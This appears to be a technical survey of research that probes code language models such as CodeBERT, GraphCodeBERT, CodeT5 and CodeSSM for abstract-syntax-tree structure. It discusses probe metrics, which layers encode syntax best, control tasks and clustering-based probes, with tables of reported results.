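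The four best trees all came from attention, and Wan and colleagues conclude that attention is a better source of trees than hidden states. They don't report scores for hidden states beyond the static embeddings, so the size of the difference is unknown. Attention gives 312 possible trees for each program (12 heads and their average, in each of 12 layers, with two distance functions), while hidden states give 24. Since Wan and colleagues report only the best result, some of attention's advantage could be luck, but it is unlikely to be all luck because three of the four best trees use the average over heads.

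Another explanation, from Hernández López and colleagues, is that an untrained distance also includes everything in the hidden states that isn't syntax. Raw hidden states could therefore produce poor trees even when a subspace of them produces good ones.

### The dispute over the metric

Wan and colleagues write each internal node as a pair of leaves and compute F1 between the pairs from the rebuilt tree and those from the real one, rather than comparing spans. In their example, the top node becomes the pair $(w_1, w_6)$, where they chose $w_6$ at random from $w_4$, $w_5$ and $w_6$.

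Hernández López and colleagues object to the random choice, which can make a block count as missing even when both trees contain it. In the running example, the block joins the assignment to `break`, so its pair could be `break` with any of the three assignment tokens. If the real tree's pair has `selected` and the rebuilt tree's has `element`, the block counts as missing. With independent choices, the pairs would agree only one time in three, and for a block with 40 tokens on one side, at most one time in 40.

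The rule can also count wrong nodes as matches. For example, the real assignment might become the pair (`selected`, `element`). A rebuilt tree that first splits after `selected` has no node for the assignment, but its top node could become the same pair.

Wan and colleagues may not have made the choices independently. If they had, they could hardly have recovered 96 per cent of parameter nodes from GraphCodeBERT unless nearly all the parameter lists were very short. Their program may use the same choice for both trees, or a fixed rule, but their description leaves this unclear.

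The other objection is that the metric compares two different kinds of tree. A rebuilt tree is binary, so it has one internal node for every gap between tokens. A real AST usually has fewer nodes with two or more children. The running example has two, the block and the assignment, while a binary tree of its four tokens has three. If the real tree is left unchanged, even the best binary tree has a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. For a list of 50 numbers, 100 binary nodes would correspond to one real node. This could explain why CodeBERT's overall F1 of 45 per cent is lower than five of its six figures for individual types of node.

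The 51 per cent score for GraphCodeBERT's attention therefore doesn't mean that half of the tree is wrong, and it can't be compared with the 0.755 that AST-Probe gets from GraphCodeBERT's hidden states. AST-Probe's trees must also match in their labels, which makes a high score harder to get. But AST-Probe was trained on 20,000 trees, can undo artificial splits, and gets credit for nodes that span a single token, all of which make a high score easier. Neither group scored its trees with the other's metric. Comparisons with the baselines still hold within each set of results, since every row uses the same scoring rule.

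Such figures are easy to mix up. Majdinasab and colleagues, for example, contrast DeepCodeProbe's low accuracies with the "over 80% accuracy" of probes on large language models, citing AST-Probe as one of the sources. But AST-Probe reports constituent F1, not accuracy, and its score is above 0.80 only in Go.

### Where later studies find errors

Later studies mostly measure parts of the tree instead of rebuilding all of it. *INSPECT* (2023) criticises earlier work for treating the AST as a whole and uses separate tasks for finer-grained concepts. Ma and colleagues test whether two nodes can be predicted to belong to the same subtree. They write that this task makes it possible to reconstruct the AST, but they score the pairs, not a reconstructed tree.

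Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) give the most useful figures on where errors occur, in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They paired keywords such as `if` and `def` with other tokens at path distances of 2 to 6 in 3,000 Python functions. They then used DirectProbe, which clusters the differences between hidden states by label, without training a classifier, and uses the nearest cluster to predict the distance for a new pair. The table gives the share of pairs for which DirectProbe predicted the correct distance, at each distance, using the last layer. CodeT5+ 2B is a 2-billion-parameter successor to CodeT5.

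| Model | Keyword paired with | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | any token | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | identifier | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| CodeT5 | any token | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| CodeT5 | identifier | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | any token | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | identifier | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

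For GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, accuracy is clearly lower at longer distances, and lower for identifiers than for tokens in general. Distances to identifiers depend on the construct. `var1` is 2 edges from `if` in `if var1:` but 3 edges away in `if var1 == var2:`. In a function definition, the function's name, a parameter and a parameter with a default value are 2, 3 and 4 edges from `def`, so confusing these distances means confusing the constructs.

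Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden states don't contain enough information to tell such constructs apart. That conclusion is too strong, because accuracy was 0.5 to 0.8 and guessing among five distances would give about 0.2. These accuracies also come from the last layer, and AST-Probe found the most syntax in an earlier one. But accuracy fell as distance grew, which supports the suspicion that AST-Probe's results for larger structures are worse than its average.

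Anand and colleagues also examined attention, and found that the weights cover at most 40 per cent of the syntactic relations between tokens and largely omit those between keywords and identifiers. They counted how often related tokens attend to each other, whereas Wan and colleagues built trees from attention by comparing where neighbouring tokens attend. The two results are compatible because two tokens can attend to the same places without attending to each other.

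How much syntax can be recovered also depends on the length of the program. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tasks to programs of up to 8,000 tokens. It compared RoCoder, a Transformer, with CodeSSM, a model of similar size that mixes information between tokens with long filters instead of attention. Both were trained on sequences of 256 tokens. Unlike RoCoder, CodeSSM retained syntactic information in programs up to eight times that length. On the longest programs, even CodeSSM became worse in its deeper layers at recognising tokens with the same parent. AST-Probe's scores are for code of fewer than 512 tokens, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for much longer files.

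Researchers can also ask a model to write out the tree. *Exploring Code Analysis* (2023) did this with a range of large language models. The recent ones had similarly high pass rates, while the older CodeLlama-13B and StarChat passed about 50 to 65 per cent of the time. Some errors were omissions, such as a missing `System` in `System.out.print(a)` or a missing access modifier, and others were structural, such as a malformed if-else. Larger models tended to do better, whereas Anand and colleagues found less syntax in the hidden states of larger models. Both results can be true, because a model can work through the code step by step as it writes out a tree, while a probe has to find the tree in the hidden states of a single layer.

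## Which layers encode tree structure best

A Transformer's layers all have the same form, but probes score very differently on them. The table gives the best layer in each study and its relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. The distance probe and the two attention measures come from Wan and colleagues, and AST-Probe comes from Hernández López and colleagues. The tasks on token routes and snippet depth come from Troshin and Chirkova, those on subtrees and token roles from Ma and colleagues, and the CodeSSM results from Wu and colleagues. Ranges cover several languages or models.

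| Measure | Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path distance | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 12 | 5 | 42 |
| AST-Probe | CodeBERT | 12 | 5 | 42 |
| AST-Probe | GraphCodeBERT | 12 | 4–5 | 33–42 |
| AST-Probe | RoBERTa | 12 | 5 or 8 | 42 or 67 |
| AST-Probe | CodeT5 encoder | 12 | 6–8 | 50–67 |
| AST-Probe | CodeBERTa | 6 | 4–5 | 67–83 |
| Token route, snippet depth | several | mostly 12 | usually 4–10 | 33–83 |
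| Same subtree | four smaller models | 12 | 2–4 | 17–33 |
| Same subtree | CodeT5+ | 24 + 24 | 4–5 | 17–21 of encoder |
| Same subtree | CodeLlama | 32 | 4–5 | 13–16 |
| Same subtree | StarCoder | 40 | 4–5 | 10–13 |
| Token role | CodeT5 encoder | 12 | about 10 | 83 |
| Trees built from attention | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 12 | 8–9 | 67–75 |
| Attention between siblings | CodeBERT | 12 | 11 | 92 |
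| Attention between siblings | GraphCodeBERT | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Siblings (DirectProbe) | CodeSSM | 12 | 8 | 67 |
| Path distance (DirectProbe) | CodeSSM | 12 | 10 | 83 |

The distance probe and AST-Probe both recover tree structure best from layers 4 and 5 of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, although they test for different arrangements of the vectors. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that all five models they studied encode the AST mostly in the middle layers.

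CodeBERTa's best layers are 4 and 5 out of 6, which are only loosely in the middle. Their numbers almost exactly match those of CodeBERT's best layers, so perhaps a model needs four or five layers to encode the tree, regardless of its total depth. But CodeT5's encoder takes six to eight. In Hewitt and Manning's results for English, the best layer moved from 7 of 12 in BERT-base to 16 of 24 in BERT-large, so relative depth varied less than layer number.

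The best layer's exact number means little, because neighbouring layers can have nearly the same score. RoBERTa's best layer is 5 in Python and Go but 8 in JavaScript. A broad plateau in the scores, with small fluctuations, would explain this better than a single layer that encodes the tree. Picking the best of 12 layers also favours layers that score well by chance. Troshin and Chirkova reduce this problem by choosing the layer on a quarter of the data and reporting its score on the rest.

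### Why the middle layers might win

The usual explanation has two parts: early layers lack context, and late layers serve the training objective.

Attention in layer 1 already reaches every token, but it can only combine static vectors. In `return not x.y()`, the call contains `x.y` and the `not` expression contains the call. A model that groups the inner parts first needs several layers to reach the outer ones, because each layer can use only the output of the layer below. CodeBERT's distance correlations rise steadily up to layer 5, which is consistent with this explanation.

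The rise to a peak at layers 4 and 5 comes from training rather than from repeated token mixing alone. When random layers replaced CodeBERT's trained ones, AST-Probe scored highest at layer 10 in Python and layer 11 in the other two languages, but its scores stayed close to those for the static embeddings.

The explanation for the late layers starts from the output. A model trained on masked tokens has to turn its last hidden state into a score for every entry $v$ in its vocabulary, roughly

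$$\text{score}(v) = e_v\cdot g(h_i^{L}),$$

where $e_v$ is the vector for that entry and $g$ is a small final transformation. The last state therefore has to identify a token. By then, the tree matters only as far as it helps to choose between tokens, so the model can let go of the rest.

Troshin and Chirkova found a contrast that this explanation predicts. In one task, they replaced every occurrence of a variable with `var` and used a probe to predict which of 15 common names the variable originally had. This resembles masked-token prediction, and the last layers were consistently best at it. Layers 4 to 10 were usually best for syntax, variable scope and data flow. They attribute the naming result to the masked-token objective, but they did not vary the objective to see whether the best layers would change.

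A late layer can also score lower while still encoding the tree. Each Transformer layer adds its output to its input, so earlier information stays in the hidden state unless a later layer cancels it. But these additions can make the information harder for a probe to recover. This affects AST-Probe more than the structural probe, because AST-Probe can't give less weight to a direction that has come to carry other information.

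### Small phrases before whole clauses

If models build trees from the inside out, small units should become readable in lower layers than large ones. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this on single-clause English sentences and separates two groups of edges in the dependency tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", the edges from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the overall structure, and the edge from "stir" to "major" belongs to a phrase.

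The method trains a structural probe for each layer $\ell$, but on a weighted average of the hidden states up to that layer:

$$m_i^{\ell} = \gamma\sum_{k=0}^{\ell} w_k h_i^{k}.$$

Training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the weights $w_k$, which add up to 1. Write $S(\ell)$ for the share of the edges in a group that the probe recovers. The expected layer is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by how much it improves the score:

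$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}{S(L)-S(0)}.$$

Suppose the score for a phrase rises from 40 to 70 per cent at layer 1, reaches 80 at layer 2 and stays there. The expected layer is then (1 × 30 + 2 × 10)/40 = 1.25. If the same gains came at layers 5 and 6, the expected layer would be 5.25.

In both BERT-base and BERT-large, and for all four sentence types tested, the overall structure had a higher expected layer than the phrases did. This is consistent with BERT assembling phrases first and then joining them. However, edges inside a phrase tend to link words that are close together in the text, so some of the difference may come from the distance between words rather than their level in the tree.

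Most layer curves fall in the later layers, but these did not. The probe for layer 12 can give most of its weight to layer 7, so its score drops little if tree structure is hard to recover from layer 12 itself. The model cannot draw on earlier layers this way, since each of its layers receives only the state from the layer below.

*Derivational Probing* also compares sentences where BERT handles subject-verb agreement correctly with sentences where it fails. In the failures, the overall structure tended to form too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. The paper infers that there is an optimal time for joining the phrases. But this inference rests on only 16 failures in 1,000 items for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large, and the two models show opposite patterns.

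In code, a model that builds the tree from the inside out would group `selected`, `=` and `element` before placing the assignment and the `break` in one block. Two comparisons in the table are consistent with this. Performance on Ma and colleagues' small-subtree task peaks at layers 2 to 4 in CodeBERT and similar models, slightly before AST-Probe's peak for the whole tree. In CodeSSM, layer 8 is best for recognising siblings (tokens with the same parent) and layer 10 is best for path distances.

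Neither comparison is strong evidence. Ma and colleagues used a different kind of probe from AST-Probe. Also, tokens in the same small subtree are usually close together in the text, and the model has position information from layer 0, so a classifier could do quite well on this task in early layers just by checking whether two pieces of code are neighbours.

### Token roles peak later

Ma and colleagues' other syntax task is to identify the role of a single token. A variable's node type is usually just `identifier`, so they took the label from the parent node. In Java, the bracket after `if` is labeled `parenthesized_expression`, and the bracket after a method name is labeled `argument_list`. There are 36 labels for Java and 33 for C and C++.

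On this task, scores mostly rose with depth. CodeT5's encoder did best around layer 10. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT improved unevenly up to layer 11 and then dropped at layer 12. UniXcoder, which was trained on both masked-token and left-to-right tasks, fell behind the others after layer 7. Ma and colleagues suspect its mixed training is responsible.

The role task peaks in later layers than the subtree task, which is initially surprising because a token's role is only the name of its parent node. Ma and colleagues suggest that deep layers encode many more properties, which makes the relations between tokens less salient. The training objective offers a more specific explanation. Predicting a masked token requires information about what kind of slot it fills. The parent's type provides much of this information, and far more than the number of edges to a token ten lines away does. On this account,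 late layers keep the syntax that helps predict tokens and lose the rest, so a probe for the whole tree performs worse.

### Attention aligns best in deep layers

Wan and colleagues also measured how well attention matches the tree, and found the best match in the deepest layers. For each attention head, they counted how many of the weights above 0.3 linked siblings. They left out adjacent tokens, so only `selected` and `element` qualify in the running example. The best head in CodeBERT was in layer 11, and 67 per cent of its high weights linked siblings. In GraphCodeBERT, the best head was in layer 12, with 59 per cent.

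To check that attention heads that align with the syntax tree respond to the code and not just to position, Wan and colleagues measured how much the heads' weights at the same positions vary between programs. One head in layer 2 mostly attends to the next token whatever the program contains, while the weights of one in layer 11 vary with the content. Wan and colleagues think deep heads align better with the tree because they capture long distances better.

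The attention score and the distance probe, which peaks at layer 5, measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The attention score covers only siblings, which are two edges apart, whereas the distance probe orders tokens across the whole program. The attention score also comes from the best of 144 heads, while the probe uses a layer's whole hidden state.

The 67 per cent figure is the share of high weights that link siblings, so it doesn't measure how many sibling pairs have high weights. Each token's weights add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3. In a list of 50 numbers, each number has 49 siblings, and the head can give high weights to only a few of them. The score can therefore be high even if attention misses most of the tree, as Anand and colleagues' re-analysis indicates.

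Wan and colleagues included any head with at least 100 high weights across 5,000 snippets, or one per 50 snippets. They don't report how many weights the 67 per cent is based on, or how often two random tokens are siblings. A head that linked each opening bracket to its closing bracket would also score well, because the two have the same parent.

Still, the result tells us something about the hidden states. Attention in layer 11 uses the states from layer 10. For each head, the model maps every state to a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ of 64 numbers, and the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ depends on

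$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}.$$

If the head picks out siblings, then two linear maps of the layer-10 states are enough to find at least some of them. In that case, layer 10 still encodes some syntax in a form that the next layer can use, even though the distance probe scores lower after layer 5.

### A model without attention

The late decline could come from the training objective or from the Transformer itself. Wu and colleagues' comparison of CodeSSM with the Transformer RoCoder is relevant because the two models are the same size and were trained on the same amount of data. CodeSSM is a state space model, so its filters are the same for every input.

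A filter gives each token a weighted sum of the tokens before it,

$$y_i = \sum_{k\ge 0} w_k\,x_{i-k},$$

where the weight $w_k$ depends only on how far back a token is. In attention, the weights also depend on what the tokens are. Each CodeSSM layer has one filter that looks back and one that looks ahead, and it multiplies their outputs.

After pretraining, CodeSSM encoded syntax better than RoCoder on the DirectProbe tasks. RoCoder got worse in its last layers, as other Transformers do, while CodeSSM's best layers were 8 and 10 of 12. If both models had the same objective, that alone can't explain why only RoCoder declined so early. The Transformer's design may be part of the cause.

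Wu and colleagues also offer a reason why particular layers do well, based on classifying the filters by frequency. A low-pass filter has weights that change slowly with distance, so it averages over long stretches of code. A high-pass filter responds to differences between nearby tokens. In layer 8, the filter over earlier tokens is high-pass and the filter over later tokens is low-pass, and layer 10 has the opposite arrangement. Both layers therefore combine nearby and distant context, while layers with two filters of the same kind tended to do worse.

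This result is more specific than anything in the Transformer studies, but it is a correlation across 12 layers. Wu and colleagues also examined the filters before choosing the thresholds for sorting them.

The test inputs fell into three groups of up to 500 tokens, 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. In the longest group, CodeSSM's deeper layers had trouble with sibling nodes, but the model still predicted data flow between variables well. Long filters seem to suit links between distant uses of a variable better than they suit local syntax.

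When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeSSM on type inference, the task of predicting the types of variables, it lost syntactic information, especially about tokens a few edges apart. RoCoder's encoding of short-range syntax improved under the same training. CodeSSM lost little syntactic information when fine-tuned to retrieve answers to programming questions.

The filters in CodeSSM's early layers had shifted towards high frequencies, which should favour short-range syntax, yet the model got worse at short-range syntax. Wu and colleagues argue that type inference pushes the model towards short-range patterns, but two filters per layer are too few to represent them. Accuracy at distances 5 and 6 also fell, which they attribute to the early layers passing on less long-range context.

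A modified version of the model with an extra path for neighbouring tokens raised the type inference F1 from 59.2 to 60.0, and another with eight filters in each direction raised it to 61.2. Both gains are modest, and better type inference does not show that the model kept more of its syntax. The same changes helped more on code search, where the score rose from 25.3 to 30.3 and 31.3 respectively.

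Transformers, like state space models, can lose information about syntax during fine-tuning. Troshin and Chirkova fine-tuned PLBART, a Transformer, on five tasks. It lost the most information about code when trained to detect defects or duplicated code, and almost none when trained to translate Python into Java. Any claim about which layers encode tree structure best therefore applies only to the model at the stage of training when it was probed.

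### Models that read left to right

CodeBERT's attention covers the whole program, so the hidden state of the first token can reflect the last one. Most large language models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, use only the decoder half of the Transformer, where each token attends to itself and the tokens before it. At every layer,

$$h_i^{\ell} = f_{\ell}(w_1,\dots,w_i),$$

so no later token can affect the state of token $i$. But later code can change the tree above it.

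Consider three lines of Python that begin in the same way:

| Code | Distance from `x` to `a` | Distance from `a` to `b` |
|---|---|---|
| `x = a + b` | 3 | 2 |
| `x = a + b * c` | 3 | 3 |
| `x = a + b + c` | 4 | 2 |

Multiplication binds more tightly than addition, so in `x = a + b * c`, `b` sits in a new node with `c`, one edge further from `a` than in `x = a + b`. In `x = a + b + c`, `a + b` sits inside a larger sum, which makes both `a` and `b` deeper. A left-to-right model produces identical states for `x`, `=`, `a`, `+` and `b` in all three lines. A structural probe must therefore predict the same distances between these tokens each time, even though the trees differ, so some of its predictions must be wrong.

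Syntactic knowledge would not help the model here, because the answer depends on code it has not yet read when it computes the states. If `* c` and `+ c` were the only continuations and equally likely, the best prediction for `a` and `b` would still be off by half an edge on average. A probe of such a model therefore partly measures how well the model predicts the code that follows.

Syntactic distances work better here. The heights at the four gaps are (2, 1, 3, 1) for `a + b + c` and (4, 3, 2, 1) for `a + b * c`. The first two gaps have the same order in both. The third must rank above them in `a + b + c` and below them in `a + b * c`, but the probe computes its value from the states of `b` and the second operator, which the model has read by then. The predictions (2, 1, 3, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.5, 0.2) would give the right binary trees, even though their first two values are the same.

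Labels can still be undetermined. For example, `[x, y]` is a `list` and `[x for x in y]` is a `list_comprehension`, but AST-Probe would predict the label from the states of `[` and `x`, which are the same in both expressions.

Ma and colleagues report results for StarCoder and CodeLlama on pairs of nodes and token roles, but not on path distances or whole trees. On the pair task, both models did best at layers 4 and 5 and then declined. Their scores rose sharply again at the last layer, which Ma and colleagues don't explain. This may be because common software for running these models returns normalised states only for the last layer, and very uneven values can make a classifier harder to train. If so, some of the decline in deep layers may also be due to the difficulty of training the classifier.

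The three large models did worse than the smaller ones at recognising token roles. Ma and colleagues suggest that syntax is harder to find in the large models' bigger hidden states, which have 6,144 dimensions in StarCoder. Reading order may also be a reason for StarCoder and CodeLlama, which process code from left to right and represent each token using only that token and the ones before it. A Java statement that starts with `x` may continue as `x = 1`, `x++` or `x.run()`, and `x` has a different role in each. An encoder can also use the tokens after `x` to represent its role.

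Troshin and Chirkova found that CodeGPT2, a small left-to-right model, was worse than the other code models at detecting a wrongly used variable. They attribute this to its using only the code to the left of each token.

Reading order may also affect how syntax builds up across layers. In GPT-2, *Derivational Probing* finds that phrases and overall structure have about the same expected layer, unlike in BERT. The paper cautions that its method suits models that see the whole sentence, since a left-to-right model also builds structure from one token to the next.

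One remedy would be to score only the distances that the code so far determines. Another would be to give the model the program twice and probe the second copy, whose tokens can attend to all of the first. This would test whether the model encodes the tree when it has access to the full program, which is closer to what the probes of CodeBERT measure.

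## Whether the probe reads the tree or learns to parse

A probe trained on thousands of parse trees can learn some grammar itself. Suppose AST-Probe receives only static embeddings, which identify each token but contain nothing about the tokens around it. It can still learn to place `+` far from variable names and `*` closer to them. The widest gaps in `a + b * c` and `a * b + c` are then beside the `+`, so the splitting algorithm keeps the multiplication together. The rebuilt trees respect operator precedence, but the probe learned that rule from its training trees rather than recovering it from the code model.

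This probe gets `(a + b) * c` wrong because the widest gap is still beside the `+`. If the hidden states also recorded which tokens are inside brackets, the probe could make the gap between `)` and `*` the widest, and the first split would be right. The states would then contain only the tokens and whether each is inside brackets, not a tree. An accurately rebuilt tree therefore doesn't show how much of the parsing the model has done.

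Researchers keep probes small to stop them from learning to parse, but *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that even linear probes memorise a great deal.

### Untrained models and RoBERTa

To test whether the probe itself learns to parse, Hernández López and colleagues use only untrained baselines. In Python, AST-Probe's F1 is about twice as high with GraphCodeBERT as with layers that have random weights. They conclude that the probe is valid because it can't learn to parse from just any informative representation.

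The gap rules out a probe that needs only static embeddings. But trained states contain much more information about neighbouring tokens, because the model has to use those tokens to fill in masked ones. A probe could combine this local information with rules it learned itself and still score far above the baselines.

The random layers are also a weaker control than they seem. A new Transformer layer usually starts with small random weights, so its attention is spread almost evenly over the program. Every token then receives roughly the same average vector. AST-Probe predicts distances and most labels from the difference between two neighbouring tokens, and in this difference the shared average cancels:

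$$(h_{i+1}+\bar v)-(h_i+\bar v) = h_{i+1}-h_i.$$

The real layers also rescale and transform the vectors, so this is only approximate. But it would explain why random layers barely improve on static embeddings in Python and Go, and do slightly worse in JavaScript.

An untrained recurrent network mixes nearby words much more, so it is a harder baseline to beat. Hewitt and Liang trained a probe to find each English word's parent in the dependency tree. The probe was right for 79.9 per cent of words with an untrained recurrent layer, 84.5 per cent with ELMo's second layer and 89.7 per cent with its first. A similar baseline for code could add each token's static embedding to those of the two or three tokens on either side. If AST-Probe did well on these summed embeddings, much of its score on code models would come from local context.

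RoBERTa's results also suggest that the scores measure something more general than knowledge of code. RoBERTa was trained on English text, yet its gain over the random layers is 82 to 86 per cent of CodeBERT's, depending on the programming language. Its training text may have included a little code, since some Wikipedia articles contain code samples. Hernández López and colleagues take this result to mean that RoBERTa captures some of the syntax of code.

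Some of what RoBERTa learned from English would help, since English text has matching brackets and lists with commas, and `if`, `for`, `not` and `return` are English words. But RoBERTa is unlikely to have learned that a Python assignment sits inside an `expression_statement`. The probe must have learned such conventions from its 20,000 training trees. RoBERTa's high score is therefore good evidence that general context and a trained probe are enough to rebuild much of a tree.

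### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. For part-of-speech tagging, "run" might get the label for adjectives wherever it occurs. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

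For dependency edges, the control randomly assigns each word one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The table gives results in per cent for ELMo's first layer. The simplest probe is linear for tagging and bilinear for edges, so it scores a possible parent by a weighted product of the parent's vector and the word's vector.

| Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
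|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding hidden layers to a probe barely improves its tagging accuracy but greatly increases its capacity to memorise. This supports using linear probes for code. But the linear probe still learns 71 per cent of the random tags, so having few parameters does not guarantee that a probe only reads out what the model encodes.

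Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe can rely more on word identity. If the same is true of code models, the layer with the highest F1 may not be the one that encodes the most syntax.

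However, control accuracy also depends on the representations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model and found that it scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that nothing in the representations helps a probe learn random labels. If a hidden state clearly identifies its word, a probe can easily learn any fixed label for that word.

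Control tasks are still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them as a baseline for probes. But Hernández López and colleagues did not include one for AST-Probe.

A control task would be easy to build by giving each distinct token a random number and setting the height at each gap to the sum of the numbers on either side. If `selected`, `=`, `element` and `break` get 3, 4, 1 and 2, the heights in the running example are (7, 5, 3). The splitting algorithm turns any list of numbers into a tree, so these heights produce trees unrelated to Python's grammar. Each token can also get a random label for the node at the gap to its left. Constituent F1 then has the same meaning as before, and the difference between the real and control scores is the probe's selectivity.

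The same random numbers would work for the structural probe, with the target distance between two tokens being the sum of their numbers. Since distances are quantities and not classes, a ratio of errors is more suitable than a difference in accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses

$$\text{error reduction} = 1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

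If the average error is 1 edge on real trees and 2.5 edges on the control, the reduction is 0.6. A value near 0 would mean the probe does no better on real trees than on random numbers.

Position needs a separate control, because tokens that are close in the text tend to be close in the tree. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faces a similar problem, because the property it probes for depends on a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. It trains a control probe on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. For ASTs, one could shuffle the true tree distances among pairs of tokens equally far apart in the text. A probe trained on the shuffled distances could learn only how tree distance depends on text distance, so any better performance by the real probe must come from something else.

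### Nonsense words and renamed variables

In another test, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences with many words replaced by invented ones of the right grammatical form. The replacements preserve each sentence's tree but remove most of its meaning, so a probe that reads only syntax should do equally well on the original and altered sentences.

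Both probes did worse. For the probe trained to find the edges of the dependency tree, the share of edges found fell by 15.4 percentage points on average across BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The structural probe was scored by rank correlation and compared with a baseline that uses only sentence length, returning the most common edges for that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from joining each word to the next.

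BERT's small lead on ordinary sentences is as important as the drop. A baseline that ignores every word scores within 0.08 of BERT on the same measure that Wan and colleagues use for code. CodeBERT scores 0.85 on that measure, but it is hard to judge how impressive that is without a similar baseline for programs.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the probes may be at fault, so they don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes learned from meaningful sentences and could use meaning as a shortcut. Invented words are also new to BERT, which often splits them into many subwords, so its hidden states may be worse for reasons unrelated to grammar.

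The natural equivalent for code is to rename variables and functions. This is a cleaner test because a parser can confirm that `selected = element` and `blick = dorf` have the same AST. A probe might, for instance, use the fact that `self` usually comes before a dot, or that a name like `get_items` usually comes before an opening bracket. If the score fell after renaming, the probe or the model must have relied on such clues.

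In Troshin and Chirkova's masking experiment, hiding names had little effect on predictions of depth and token routes. This is some evidence that names matter less in code than words do in English, but neither task requires a whole tree.

### Closeness in the text

Distance in the text also biases structural probes' estimates of distance in the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured this on 80,000 English sentences they generated from a small grammar. Besides the 0.4 drop in accuracy when three words separate subject and verb, they found that a single extra noun could cause errors. In sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe was wrong more often than right, and it tended to link the verb to both nouns. It did worse when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb was ungrammatical.

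The probe was more accurate on subjects and verbs that were close together, even when they were deeper in the tree. In "the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost pair ("fox" and "protects") is adjacent and the outermost pair ("mouse" and "moves") is far apart, and the probe did better on the inner pairs. Diego-Simón and colleagues think the training data may partly explain the errors, since most linked words in it are neighbours. The errors could also come from the language models, or from syntax that a linear map can't extract.

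Word predictability made little difference to the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from this that the probes should handle nonsensical sentences well, which is hard to reconcile with the results on invented words. But an unlikely real word still has a familiar meaning and grammatical role, while an invented word offers only its ending and position as clues. The probes also remained far more accurate than a baseline that used distance in the text, so closeness can't explain all of their success.

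A test for code could use calls with different numbers of arguments. In both `f()` and `f(a, b, c)`, the two brackets are siblings, so their path distance is 2. A probe that reads the tree should predict about 2 for both calls, while one that relies on how close the brackets are in the text should predict a larger distance for `f(a, b, c)`.

### Probing without a trained map

Anand and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using DirectProbe, which clusters labelled points instead of training a classifier. Here each point is the difference between two tokens' hidden states, and its label is the path distance between the tokens.

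*DirectProbe* (2021) describes an algorithm in which each point starts as its own cluster. The algorithm then keeps merging the two closest clusters with the same label, as long as the merged cluster doesn't overlap one with a different label. A cluster covers all the space between its points (their convex hull), so two clusters can overlap even if they have no points in common. Once no more merges are possible, each new point gets the label of the nearest cluster.

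Anand and colleagues paired 22 keywords with tokens of any kind in one experiment and with identifiers in the other. Each experiment had 1,300 pairs for every distance. They used 80 per cent of the pairs to build the clusters and 20 per cent for testing.

The table gives the results for the last layer. The two overall accuracies are averages over the five distances.

| Model | Clusters, any token | Accuracy, any token | Clusters, identifier | Accuracy, identifier | Identifier at 2 edges | Identifier at 6 edges |
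|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 9 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| CodeT5 | 10 | 0.71 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| CodeT5+ 220M | 11 | 0.65 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| CodeT5+ 220M bimodal | 10 | 0.53 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| CodeT5+ 770M | 9 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
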